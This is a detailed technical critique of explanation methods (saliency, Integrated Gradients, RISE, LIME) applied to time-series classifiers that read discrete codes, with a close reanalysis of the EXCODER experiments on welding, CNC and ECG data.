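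RISE ranks the positions in the same order as Integrated Gradients, but all its scores are positive. Position 3 gets 0.275 even though replacing its code with the unknown token would leave the probability unchanged. A RISE score therefore has to be interpreted relative to the scores of the other positions.

The methods disagree most about position 3, which Saliency ranks first and Integrated Gradients gives zero importance. Replacing code 31 there with the unknown token does not change the probability, because the effects of the two coordinates cancel. But replacing it with code 7 would raise the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, so the classifier is very sensitive to which code is at position 3.

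The scores also depend on where training places the unknown token. If it had ended up at $(2, 1)$, the same point as code 7, Integrated Gradients would give the four positions 0, 0.1, −0.2 and 0. Position 3 would have the largest absolute attribution, although the classifier's output for the real sequence would be the same.

### From a code back to the signal

"Position 2" means little to a cardiologist, so the score has to be mapped back onto the recording. Hahn and colleagues chose 25 time steps per code as a compromise between local detail and segments long enough to show a recognisable pattern. Position $i$ covers steps $25(i-1)+1$ to $25i$, so position 2 covers steps 26 to 50, and a display would shade all 25 of them with the same intensity. The group's institute at the University of Wuppertal has built such a display for arc welding. According to TMDT's *Dashboard on real welding data*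 (2026), it shows engineers which stretch of the current and voltage signals led the model to classify a weld as defective.

The shading can't distinguish between time steps within a segment. If a single code covers both welding signals, the shading can't distinguish between them either, so an engineer would learn when something important happened but not whether it was in the current or the voltage.

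A code may also depend on parts of the signal outside its segment, which is a less visible problem. An encoder output's receptive field is the part of the input that can influence it, and in many encoders the receptive fields of neighbouring outputs overlap. The image encoder in *Causal Intervention Framework for Variational Auto Encoder Mechanistic Interpretability* (Roy, 2025) has three convolutional layers, each of which combines windows of 4 × 4 values and moves two values at a time. Outputs of the first layer depend on windows 4 pixels wide, those of the second on $4 + 3 \times 2 = 10$, and those of the third on $10 + 3 \times 4 = 22$. Neighbouring outputs of the third layer are only 8 pixels apart. In a time-series encoder with the same layers, each code would stand for 8 steps but depend on 22, including 14 outside its segment.

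The shading is accurate if the encoder processes each 25-step segment of the recording separately. But if its receptive field is 75 steps wide, a spike at step 60 may determine the code for steps 26 to 50, and a cardiologist would search the shaded segment for a cause that lies in the next one. Hahn and colleagues give the segment length but not the receptive field. Anyone with access to the encoder could test for this problem by changing the signal outside a segment and checking whether the segment's code changes.

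Overlap also affects methods that replace codes. If three neighbouring codes all reflect the same spike, replacing one leaves the information in the other two. RISE may then give each code a modest score, even though the classifier depends heavily on the spike.

SAX has a milder version of this problem. Each letter describes the average of one segment, but SAX first rescales the whole series, so values outside the segment can change its letter. Suppose a segment's average is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, which makes it a "d" in the four-letter alphabet. If a spike elsewhere doubled the standard deviation without moving the mean, the segment's average would be only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and its letter would become "c".

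Yang and colleagues tested a mapping of this kind on images. For each class, they collected the 100 codes that most often had high saliency, blanked out the matching patches in test images and gave the images to separate classifiers that read pixels. When the saliency scores came from their best code classifier, this blanked about 42 of the 256 patches. The accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, fell by 46.6 percentage points from 56.1%. Blanking the 100 most frequent codes instead removed more of the image, about 64 patches, but lowered accuracy by only 41.9 points. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, the drops were 9.5 and 7.3 points. Patches under high-scoring codes evidently contain much of what identifies the object. However, the experiment doesn't show whether a code also reflects the patches around it, and the saliency scores came from a different classifier than the ones that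 lost accuracy.

### The encoder's choice of code

Even with a perfect mapping, the explanation covers only the second half of the model, from the codes to the prediction. The three formulas don't show why the encoder turned 25 voltages into code 31 rather than code 7. The reason could be the height of the QRS spike, a slow drift in the recording or noise from a loose electrode.

This matters most when the model is wrong. If the encoder gives a normal segment the code that usually goes with an arrhythmia, the classifier may respond sensibly to that code. The attribution would correctly show that the code at position 4 drove the prediction, but it would not show the encoder's mistake. With a raw-signal classifier, Integrated Gradients covers everything from the voltages to the score. Explanations based on codes seem simpler partly because they leave out the encoder.

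One partial check is the distance between the encoder's output and the code selected for it. Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, define the quantisation error as the average squared distance over all codes in a sequence. A large error means that the codes represent the input poorly. They tested whether this error could be used to detect unfamiliar data, using a model trained on one type of weld joint and tested on another. On a score that combines prediction quality on familiar data with the drop on data flagged as unfamiliar, the quantisation error reached 0.20 and the reconstruction error 0.28. The best signal, at 0.35, was how improbable each code was given the codes before it. The differences are not large relative to the variation between training runs (0.07 to 0.08), but they suggest that an unfamiliar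 weld can produce codes that fit well individually but form an unusual sequence. A good fit between segment and code is therefore weak evidence that the input is normal, and a bad fit does not show which feature of the signal led to the choice of code.

The choice of code can itself be explained. The nearest-code step has no useful gradient, but the distances it compares do. In the two-code example, the squared distance was 0.80 greater for the rejected code than for the chosen one. This margin changes smoothly with the signal, so Integrated Gradients could divide it among the voltages. But this would bring back the long list of time steps that the codes were supposed to replace, and the question of what voltage means "missing". A full explanation would need both the importance of the codes and a separate map of the raw signal for every important code.

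Hahn and colleagues suggest that future work train the encoder and classifier together. Joint training might produce codes better suited to classification, but an attribution that starts at the codes would still leave out the encoder.

### Changes that the codebook absorbs

Roy ran into the nearest-code step from the other side, by changing the numbers just before it. The study compared six kinds of autoencoder on five image datasets, with three training runs for each combination. One of the six was a VQ-VAE with 512 codes, and the others had continuous latent variables (the numbers between encoder and decoder). Roy moved one latent dimension at a time through values from −3 to 3 and measured how much the reconstructed image changed. The average size of that change is the "causal effect strength":

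$$\text{CES}(i) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\|D(z) - D(\tilde{z}_i)\|_2\,\right]$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $z$ is the original latent vector, and $\tilde{z}_i$ is $z$ with dimension $i$ changed. On dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, the standard continuous autoencoder scored 8.231 and the VQ-VAE scored 0.166. Only one of the VQ-VAE's ten dimensions had an effect above 1.

The VQ-VAE's codes matter, because its decoder receives nothing else and the model had the lowest reconstruction loss of the six on dSprites. According to Roy, they can seem unimportant because the quantiser moves each altered vector back to the nearest code, which is often the one it had before.

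In the two-code example, moving the second coordinate of $(0.8, 0.1)$ from −3 to 3 never crosses the boundary between the codes, because only the first coordinate matters there. The measured effect is zero, even if swapping the codes would change the whole picture. The result depends on whether the sweep crosses a boundary, so it does not measure what the codes do once the model has chosen them.

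The results on the other datasets fit this reading. On 3DShapes, a set of rendered coloured objects, the VQ-VAE's effect was 9.424, against 22.848 for the standard autoencoder, although Roy describes the VQ-VAE's effects as nearly zero on every dataset. The VQ-VAE's effect ranged from 2% of the standard autoencoder's on dSprites to 54% on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys. Sweeping latent values from −3 to 3 suits continuous models because their training keeps those values close to a standard normal distribution. VQ-VAE training doesn't do this, so the same sweep may cross many boundaries between codes in one codebook and almost none in another.

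Another of Roy's measures, "specificity", was misleading in the opposite direction. It is high when a change affects only a small part of the image. On dSprites, it was about 0.19 for the continuous models and over 200,000 for the VQ-VAE, because hardly any pixels had changed and the entropy in the formula's denominator was therefore almost zero. Taken at face value, the measures would mean that the VQ-VAE's latent dimensions had almost no influence but were extremely precise.

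The adapted methods of Hahn and colleagues avoid this problem because they start after the nearest-code step, at the vectors the classifier reads. However, their gradients still describe movements to points between codes, which never occur when the model is in use. Roy instead proposes swapping one code for another and measuring the effect. Each individual code would be one the model could really receive, and the swaps would show that position 3 in the four-code example matters. But a sequence of eight codes from a codebook of 512 has 4,088 possible single swaps, and many of them would combine codes into waveforms that no heart produces.

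## Whether explanation methods agree more on codes

In the main test of this claim, the *EXCODER* experiment, Hahn and colleagues applied the same attribution methods to classifiers that take raw signals as input and to classifiers that take codes. The experiment's design also matters for the claims about faithfulness and retraining.

### The design of the experiment

Hahn and colleagues used three datasets. The welding data are recordings of current and voltage during arc welding, and the CNC data are vibration measurements from computer-controlled machine tools during normal and anomalous operation. The ECG data are recordings of single heartbeats.

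| Dataset | Signals per recording | Training / validation / test | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding | 2 | 126,000 / 15,000 / 15,000 | 57%, 43% |
| CNC | 3 | 13,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 96%, 4% |
| ECG | 1 | 87,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 83%, 7%, 7%, 3%, 1% |

The CNC results are the least trustworthy because only about 40 of the roughly 1,000 test recordings would belong to the rarer class, which makes up 4% of the data.

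Four classifiers take the raw signal as input: DLinear, TimesNet, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a Transformer. DLinear is built from linear layers, TimesNet rearranges a series into two dimensions to find repeating patterns, and the MLP is a plain network in which every unit of one layer feeds into every unit of the next. Five more classifiers take codes as input: three MLPs, one each for VQ-VAE codes, DVAE codes and SAX letters, and two Transformers, one each for VQ-VAE codes and DVAE codes. Only the MLP and the Transformer appear in both groups, so only they allow a direct comparison between raw signals and codes.

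Even those comparisons are not perfectly matched, because Hahn and colleagues tuned each classifier's settings separately. This is fair in that each classifier gets its best configuration, but two rows of the results can differ in more than the input. For example, the MLP trained on codes may be larger or smaller than the one trained on voltages. Hahn and colleagues then trained each chosen configuration five times from different random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation.

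The abstract says that explanations on codes remain faithful "without sacrificing classification performance", and TMDT repeats the claim on its website. However, the paper does not report any classifier's accuracy on undamaged inputs. The closest figures are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, averaged over inputs with more and more parts removed. These averages depend both on how well a classifier performs on undamaged inputs and on how much its performance drops as parts are removed.

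The same group's 2025 study on detecting unfamiliar welds fills part of the gap. Hahn and colleagues reported F1 scores of 0.52 for an MLP on raw signals, 0.50 for an MLP on VQ-VAE codes and 0.65 for a Transformer on VQ-VAE codes. The MLP did almost as well on codes as on raw signals, but this may mean little, because the two MLPs had accuracies of 54% and 51%, and always guessing the more common class would have been right for 53% of the validation welds. The Transformer did better, but the study had no raw-signal Transformer to compare it with, and the one on codes had also learned to predict the next code in a sequence. The study also split the welding data differently from *EXCODER*, so its results can't replace the ones missing from that paper.

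### Agreement by classifier and dataset

To measure agreement, Hahn and colleagues treat the attributions from two methods as vectors $a$ and $b$ and compute their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 if one vector is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if the two are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths removes differences in scale, so a method with scores around 0.01 can agree perfectly with one with scores around 10. The table shows the mean agreement for each classifier, with the average over the three datasets in the last column.

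| Classifier | Input | CNC | ECG | Welding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | raw | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| TimesNet | raw | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| MLP | raw | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| MLP | VQ-VAE codes | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| MLP | DVAE codes | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| MLP | SAX letters | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Transformer | raw | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
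| Transformer | VQ-VAE codes | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Transformer | DVAE codes | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Pooling all the classifiers exaggerates the effect of codes. Average agreement is 0.74 for the four raw-signal classifiers and 0.83 for the five code classifiers, but three of those five are MLPs, which have higher agreement than Transformers on every kind of input they share. For the same type of classifier, codes raise agreement by 0.06 to 0.09 for the MLP and about 0.04 for the Transformer. An MLP on raw signals, at 0.79, has higher agreement than a Transformer on either kind of code.

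Most of the MLP's gain in agreement between explanation methods comes from the ECG data, where VQ-VAE codes raised agreement from 0.71 to 0.90. The codes raised agreement by 0.05 on Welding and lowered it by 0.05 on CNC. Without the ECG data, average agreement would be 0.835 for both raw signals and VQ-VAE codes.

With both kinds of code, agreement between explanation methods for the Transformer rose on ECG and Welding and fell by 0.05 on CNC. The Transformer's gains are less certain because its agreement on raw signals varied a lot between training runs. The standard deviation was 0.09 on Welding and 0.06 on ECG, compared with 0.01 on both with VQ-VAE codes.

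Hahn and colleagues write that the DVAE with an MLP has the highest agreement on CNC and Welding. In their results, SAX is 0.01 higher on both, but that is no more than the standard deviation between runs, so the two are effectively tied. SAX is the only one of the three that raised the MLP's agreement by at least 0.04 on every dataset. Hahn and colleagues also describe agreement for the VQ-VAE with an MLP as consistently high, although on CNC it is lower than for three of the four raw-signal classifiers.

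### The chance level of cosine similarity

A score of 0.8 looks impressive to anyone used to correlation coefficients, for which 0 means no relationship. Cosine similarity behaves differently when the scores can't be negative. Suppose two methods ignore the classifier altogether and give every feature a random score between 0 and 1. The average product of two such scores is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$, and the average square of a score is $\frac{1}{3}$. With many features, the cosine is therefore close to

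$$\frac{1/4}{1/3} = 0.75$$

This average is about 0.76 for eight features and 0.75 for 200, so having fewer features does not by itself explain why cosine similarity went up. Individual comparisons vary more with eight features (a standard deviation of about 0.11, against 0.02), but averaging over thousands of recordings removes most of that variation. The overlap between two methods' top five features depends far more on the number of features, as the earlier comparison of 200 time steps with eight codes showed.

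The shape of the attributions has a much larger effect. If both methods draw independent scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the cosine approaches

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The chance level is only 0.1 if each method gives a score of 1 to a random tenth of the features and 0 to the rest, but it is close to 1 if all the scores are nearly the same. A completely flat attribution, which doesn't show which features matter, has a cosine of about 0.87 with a list of uniform random scores. The MLPs on codes average about the same, at 0.86 to 0.88.

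Real attributions need not be uniform, so this doesn't mean that their agreement is due to chance, nor is TimesNet's average of 0.70 evidence that its explanations agree less than random ones would. Each classifier has its own chance level, which depends on how concentrated its attributions are, and the table does not include it. Shuffling the positions in one of the two attributions and recomputing the cosine would give an estimate. Without that estimate, an increase from 0.79 to 0.86 could mean that the methods converged on the same features or that their scores became more even.

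The four-code example from the discussion of attribution methods shows how misleading the cosine can be. Each RISE score in that example is exactly 0.275 plus a quarter of the Integrated Gradients score, so the two sets of scores contain the same information. The next table compares the cosine with the ordinary correlation coefficient, which first subtracts each method's average score.

| Methods compared | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
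|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and RISE | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Saliency and RISE | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Saliency and Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Saliency and RISE have the highest cosine similarity because all their scores are positive, even though they disagree about which code is most important. The cosine similarity is much lower for the two methods with identical rankings because one of them, Integrated Gradients, gives one code a score of zero and another a negative score.

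Measured agreement therefore depends heavily on how negative scores are treated. Hahn and colleagues' formulas for saliency and RISE can't produce negative scores, but Integrated Gradients and LIME can. Taking absolute values in the four-code example would raise the average of the three cosines from 0.65 to 0.78, a larger increase than codes produced on average for any classifier. Hahn and colleagues don't specify whether they compared signed or absolute scores. Absolute scores seem more likely, because averages between 0.65 and 0.90 for every classifier would be surprising with signed scores. In that case, the chance level is well above zero.

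It is also unclear whether the Transformers' agreement scores include attention maps. Saliency, Integrated Gradients, RISE and LIME form six pairs, and adding attention makes ten. If the six pairs averaged 0.86 for the Transformer on VQ-VAE codes, as they do for the MLP, an average of 0.63 across the four pairs with attention would bring the overall average down to 0.77. The gap between MLPs and Transformers might then be due to the inclusion of attention rather than to the classifiers. Comparing a Transformer on raw signals with one on codes is safer, provided that both scores include attention or both exclude it.

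Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, who relied on the top five to ten features rather than on the raw scores that a cosine compares. The study proposes measuring the overlap in top features, as well as stricter measures that require the shared features to have the same rank or sign. For a cardiologist with eight codes, the share of heartbeats for which two methods rank the same code highest would be easier to interpret than a cosine of 0.86. If the methods ranked the codes at random, that share would be about one in eight.

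### Possible sources of the gain

If the gain is real, it doesn't seem to require a learned codebook. SAX letters raised the MLP's average agreement as much as VQ-VAE and DVAE codes did. All three methods divide the signal into segments, replace each segment with a symbol from a finite list and give the classifier a way to represent a missing symbol. The experiment changes these things together, so it can't show which of them raised agreement.

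Segments are the simplest candidate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) examined how the way a signal is divided into segments affects SHAP, an attribution method that divides a prediction among features according to their average contribution across different combinations of features. The number of segments mattered more than the method used to place the cuts, and segments of equal length did as well as the alternatives or better. The study measured the quality of the explanations rather than the agreement between methods, so it supports this candidate only indirectly. It does fit the strong results for SAX, which also uses equal segments.

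Using segments can raise the cosine similarity between two methods' scores even when the scores are unrelated. If two methods give each time step a uniform random score, averaging the scores over blocks of 25 steps raises the expected cosine from 0.75 to 0.99, because the fluctuations mostly cancel. Hahn and colleagues do not average scores over time in this way, because each method scores a code directly. But saliency on codes sums the absolute gradients over all the dimensions of an embedding, and summing many positive numbers tends to even out differences between positions.

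A control could separate the effect of segments from the effect of codes by averaging the raw-signal MLP's attributions over the same 25-step segments and computing the agreement again. If agreement rose from 0.79 to about 0.87, codes would have added nothing beyond a coarser display. This control would not require training another classifier.

Using segments could also produce a real improvement in agreement. *GRANITE* (2026), a method for finding regions of the data in which explanations agree, traces disagreement to differences in how attribution methods represent missing features and how they divide up effects that depend on several features at once. Dependence between features is enough to cause disagreement, even if the classifier simply adds up their effects. Neighbouring voltages in a heartbeat are highly dependent, since the value at one time step nearly determines the next. Removing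 one step and leaving its neighbours creates a signal that no heart produces, and different methods handle this differently. Whole segments probably depend on each other less. If so, using them would improve agreement by reducing a cause of disagreement, though this benefit would not be specific to codes.

The methods may also represent missing information more uniformly on codes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they share a baseline and a way of altering the input, among other things. On codes, Integrated Gradients and RISE both use the trained "unknown" token. On raw signals, the paper gives zero as an example replacement value for the deletion test but does not specify what each attribution method uses. If the methods had less in common on raw signals, part of the gain in agreement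 would come from the shared token. In the SHAP study, however, the choice between zeros and average values for missing segments made only a small difference, which is some evidence against a large effect.

Finally, a classifier that reads codes may learn different relationships between input and class, and because it is tuned separately, it can also be a different size. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows how much attributions can depend on the choice of model. Across 20 datasets, it compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three features differed, and in 8.0% the two models had no top-three feature in common. The paper compares models rather than attribution methods, so it does not show how large the effect is in the welding or ECG data. But its results make it harder to assume that two MLPs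 with similar accuracy are interchangeable when explaining predictions.

None of these accounts fits the CNC results well. Codes also shorten the input, group time steps and introduce the unknown token on that dataset, yet agreement fell in three of the five like-for-like comparisons. The raw-signal attributions there may already have been very flat, with a high chance level of agreement, which the shuffling test could check.

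### Agreement and correctness

Researchers have used agreement to judge explanations at least since Jain and Wallace's 2019 study of attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) calls this practice "agreement as evaluation" and extends the test to a transformer-based model and more recent attribution methods. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) questions the practice. If attention must match existing attribution methods to count as an explanation, those methods become the standard, although nobody has shown that they are right.

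Two methods can disagree because they measure different things. In a linear classifier, saliency is the size of a time step's weight, while Integrated Gradients multiplies the weight by the difference between the measured voltage and the baseline. A time step with a large weight and a voltage equal to the baseline gets a high saliency score and an Integrated Gradients attribution of zero. Both are correct, because changing the voltage would change the prediction a lot, but its current value contributes nothing relative to the baseline. This may be why agreement is only 0.69 on ECG and Welding for DLinear, the simplest classifier in the experiment. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes the same argument about neural networks in general, attributing most disagreement to how the methods measure effects rather than to differences in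 their quality.

Some disagreement is unavoidable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, including a form of faithfulness. Different methods give up different properties. The taxonomy recommends investigating a disagreement before drawing any conclusion from it, starting with whether both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail. In the comparison on codes, the level of detail is the same because every method scores whole codes. The output may differ, because the formulas for saliency and Integrated Gradients use the model's output for a class, while the formula for RISE uses the class probability.

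A classifier can also be trained to make explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by including agreement between the methods' attributions in the training objective. Users of such a classifier would face fewer contradictions, which would help because people often lack a principled way to resolve them. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses showed people either using arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. But the agreement would result from the training objective, so showing that the explanations were faithful would require separate evidence.

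Hahn and colleagues write that disagreement between explanation methods isn't necessarily bad, because different methods can capture different aspects of a model, and they treat agreement as only one of several tests. This follows the advice of Nauta and colleagues to combine evaluation methods that together cover as many properties of an explanation as possible. Yet Hahn and colleagues also write that high agreement suggests the highlighted features are truly influential, which is a stronger claim than a cosine similarity can support. They conclude that attributions on codes are more stable, but this confuses agreement between methods with stability, which they measured separately by retraining.

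In the CNC results, the attribution methods agree even on features that seem to have no influence on the classifier's decision. Their agreement is 0.84 for DLinear and 0.83 for the raw-signal Transformer, compared with 0.80 for the MLP on VQ-VAE codes. Yet both DLinear and the Transformer have an average F1 score of 0.49 when random parts of the input are removed, and removing the features that the attribution methods ranked highest makes no measurable difference. A classifier that always predicts the more common class would also average 0.49 on this dataset, with 0.98 for that class and 0 for the other, so these two classifiers probably give the same answer for almost every recording. Their class scores may still vary slightly with the input, which gives the attribution methods something to describe, but the decision hardly depends on the input.

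## Whether the highlighted codes are the ones the classifier uses

Explanation methods can agree on codes that have no influence on the prediction. Hahn and colleagues use a more direct check, a deletion test, in which they remove the highlighted codes and see whether the classifier gets worse. They also propose a measure called Similar Subsequence Accuracy, for which they look up the highlighted codes in the training data.

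### The deletion test step by step

An attribution method first ranks the features of each recording by importance. Hahn and colleagues replace the top-ranked features, then the next ones, and track the classifier's F1 score as more and more of the input disappears. Codes give way to the "unknown" token and raw values to a fixed value such as zero. The area under the resulting curve is the average F1 over the whole removal. They then do the same in random order and subtract:

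$$\text{score} = \text{AUC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{ranked}}$$

Suppose a classifier reads four codes and its F1 changes as follows.

| Codes replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Most important first | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The areas are 0.60 and 0.475, so the score is 0.125. Both curves start at the same point because nothing is missing yet, and end at the same point because every recording has become the same row of unknown tokens. A score of zero means the ranking was no better than chance, and a negative score means it was worse than chance.

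The highest score a method can reach depends on the classifier and the dataset. Once everything has been removed, the classifier predicts the same class for every recording. If that is the most common class, F1 is about 0.49 on CNC, 0.36 on Welding and 0.18 on ECG. A CNC classifier with an average F1 of 0.55 under random removal can therefore drop only about 0.06 before it reaches that level, while an ECG classifier with an average of 0.43 can drop 0.25. A score of 0.06 may be excellent on CNC but poor on ECG.

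### Scores on codes and on raw signals

Classifiers that take raw signals as input had the best score on two of the three datasets: 0.21 on ECG, for the MLP with Integrated Gradients, and 0.25 on Welding, for DLinear with RISE. On CNC, the best score was 0.08, for the MLP on VQ-VAE codes with saliency.

The CNC result is weak evidence for codes. Of the 39 scores on that dataset, 25 lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and the largest of so many noisy scores will look good partly by luck. The score of 0.08 has a standard deviation of 0.03 across training runs, and Integrated Gradients scored −0.03 on the same classifier. RISE's score of 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.01, is better evidence that some ranking of these codes beats chance.

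The next table gives the ECG and Welding scores for the two types of classifier that Hahn and colleagues trained on both kinds of input.

| Dataset | Classifier | Input | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | RISE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | MLP | raw | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| | MLP | VQ-VAE codes | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| | MLP | DVAE codes | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
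| | MLP | SAX letters | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | Transformer | raw | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | Transformer | VQ-VAE codes | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| | Transformer | DVAE codes | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Welding | MLP | raw | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| | MLP | VQ-VAE codes | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| | MLP | DVAE codes | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| | MLP | SAX letters | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
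| | Transformer | raw | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| | Transformer | VQ-VAE codes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| | Transformer | DVAE codes | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The effect of using codes instead of raw signals depends mainly on the attribution method. LIME scored higher on codes in nine of the ten like-for-like comparisons, and Integrated Gradients scored lower in nine of ten. RISE always scored lower on codes when the classifier was an MLP and always higher when it was a Transformer. Attention maps, which exist only for the Transformers, never scored above 0.07.

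Hahn and colleagues conclude that attribution works about as well on codes as on raw signals. Averaged over the four methods in the table, that is roughly right. The one large exception is the MLP on ECG, where the average falls from 0.18 on raw signals to 0.12 on VQ-VAE codes, 0.11 on DVAE codes and 0.06 on SAX letters.

These scores also show that agreement is a poor indicator of faithfulness. On ECG, the MLP on VQ-VAE codes had the highest agreement of any classifier, yet LIME scored only 0.17 on it and Integrated Gradients 0.04.

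### Why LIME does better on codes

The most likely reason is the number of features, since LIME has to estimate one coefficient for each. Eight codes have only 256 combinations of present and missing, so LIME could test them all. When the features are 200 time steps, removing one voltage barely changes the prediction, so sampling noise can easily hide the effect.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, found a similar weakness in KernelSHAP, which, like LIME, fits a linear model to altered copies of the input. They measured the relative drop in the class probability as the top-ranked time steps were removed, so a higher score is better. On raw ECGs, KernelSHAP scored 0.150 for a Transformer, compared with 0.156 for a random ranking. The corresponding scores were 0.025 and 0.047 for a convolutional network,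 and 0.099 and 0.088 for a recurrent network. Integrated Gradients scored 0.581, 0.313 and 0.326 on the same three networks. The networks had been trained on partly corrupted recordings, so an unfamiliar fill value can't explain KernelSHAP's failure.

If the number of features is the cause, LIME should improve just as much on raw signals cut into 25-step segments. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* notes that segments also reduce SHAP's running time by orders of magnitude. The SAX results partly support this explanation. On Welding, LIME scored 0.10 with SAX letters and 0.09 with VQ-VAE codes, so learning the codebook added nothing. But on ECG, it scored 0.07 with SAX letters and 0.17 with either kind of learned code, and both of those MLPs used segments.

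### Zeros against the "unknown" token

The classifiers on codes were trained on inputs with missing features, marked by an "unknown" token. Hahn and colleagues describe no such training for the raw-signal classifiers, which may never have been trained on a recording with a block of zeros in the middle. When their F1 falls, the cause may be lost information or the unfamiliar input.

Zeros lower the random-removal average for raw signals, and training with the token raises it for codes. The effect on the deletion score is harder to predict, because that score is a difference between two areas. The raw-signal score will be too low if zeros do damage wherever they are placed, since the random curve then also falls quickly, and too high if they do extra damage at the top-ranked positions.

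Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the fill value can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. Take a model with weights 1 and 3 and inputs 4 and 1, so that the features contribute 4 and 3 to the output. Setting the first feature to zero changes the output more than setting the second to zero, but a small amount of noise changes the output three times as much when added to the second feature as when added to the first. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, RISE and Integrated Gradients get the best possible deletion score when the fill value is zero, while saliency does when the fill is added uniform noise. They also ranked more than 15 methods on an image classifier, and the order changed with the fill value.

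#### The 0.25 on Welding

If Hahn and colleagues used zeros as the fill, the 0.25 with RISE comes from a nearly ideal match of model, method and fill, because DLinear is linear. On codes, RISE also has a matching fill, the unknown token, but the MLPs and Transformers are not linear.

The size of the score is also odd. DLinear's F1 averages 0.52 under random removal, so it averages 0.27 when the features that RISE ranks highest are removed first. Labelling every weld satisfactory would give an F1 of 0.36, and labelling every weld substandard would give 0.30. DLinear must therefore have been wrong more often than right for part of the removal.

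This can easily happen with a linear model. If four features contribute 3, 2, −1 and −2, the total is 2 and the model predicts the positive class. Removing the 3 leaves −1, which reverses the prediction. RISE has correctly found the evidence for the class, but it scores well partly because the opposing evidence stays in place, not only because information was removed. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients scored just 0.12 on DLinear despite the proof. If Hahn and colleagues ranked its attributions by absolute value, the test removed evidence for and against the class together.

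#### The 0.21 on ECG

The ECG classifiers' usual inputs already contain zeros. The heartbeats were prepared with the procedure in *ECG Heartbeat Classification* (Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh, 2018), which scales the signal to between 0 and 1, cuts out a stretch 1.2 times as long as the typical interval between beats, and pads it with zeros to a fixed length. At 75 beats per minute and 125 measurements per second, that stretch is 120 steps long, so 80 steps of a 200-step recording would be padding.

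The padding probably inflates the score. Replacing a zero with a zero does nothing, so 40% of the steps in random removal have no effect in this example. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives padding an attribution of zero, so a ranking by size leaves it until last. Suppose F1 falls evenly from 0.8 to 0.2 as the beat itself disappears. The random order has an area of 0.50. An order that leaves the padding until last but is otherwise random has an area of $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.38$. The difference gives a score of 0.12 without any knowledge of which part of the heartbeat matters. Integrated Gradients on codes doesn't get this advantage, because a code that stands for padding still differs from the unknown token.

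The result is probably not just an artefact, because Integrated Gradients also did far better than chance on ECGs in the fairer test by Turbé and colleagues. But the gap between 0.21 on raw signals and 0.17 on codes is small enough that the padding could explain it.

#### The 0.08 on CNC

Replacing hidden codes with the unknown token favours the winning method in one respect, because a drop in F1 is more likely to reflect lost information. It could also make the score too low, since a classifier trained with missing codes learns not to depend on any single one. But few training sequences contained many unknown tokens, so the later steps of the deletion test are unfamiliar to these classifiers too.

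The imbalance between the CNC classes is a bigger problem. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that a fill value can resemble one class, so replacing features with it hardly affects recordings the classifier assigns to that class. Their score compares replacing the least important time steps first with replacing the most important first. For one network on FordA, a benchmark with two classes, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.173 with zeros as the fill. A penalty for the difference between the classes reduced this to 0.000. Because each class had 300 recordings, one must have scored about 0.35 and the other about 0.

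If a CNC classifier defaults to "normal" whenever too much is missing, its accuracy on the normal recordings won't drop. Any drop in the score then comes from the 40 or so anomalous recordings, where each additional mistake lowers the share of anomalies found by about 2.5 percentage points.

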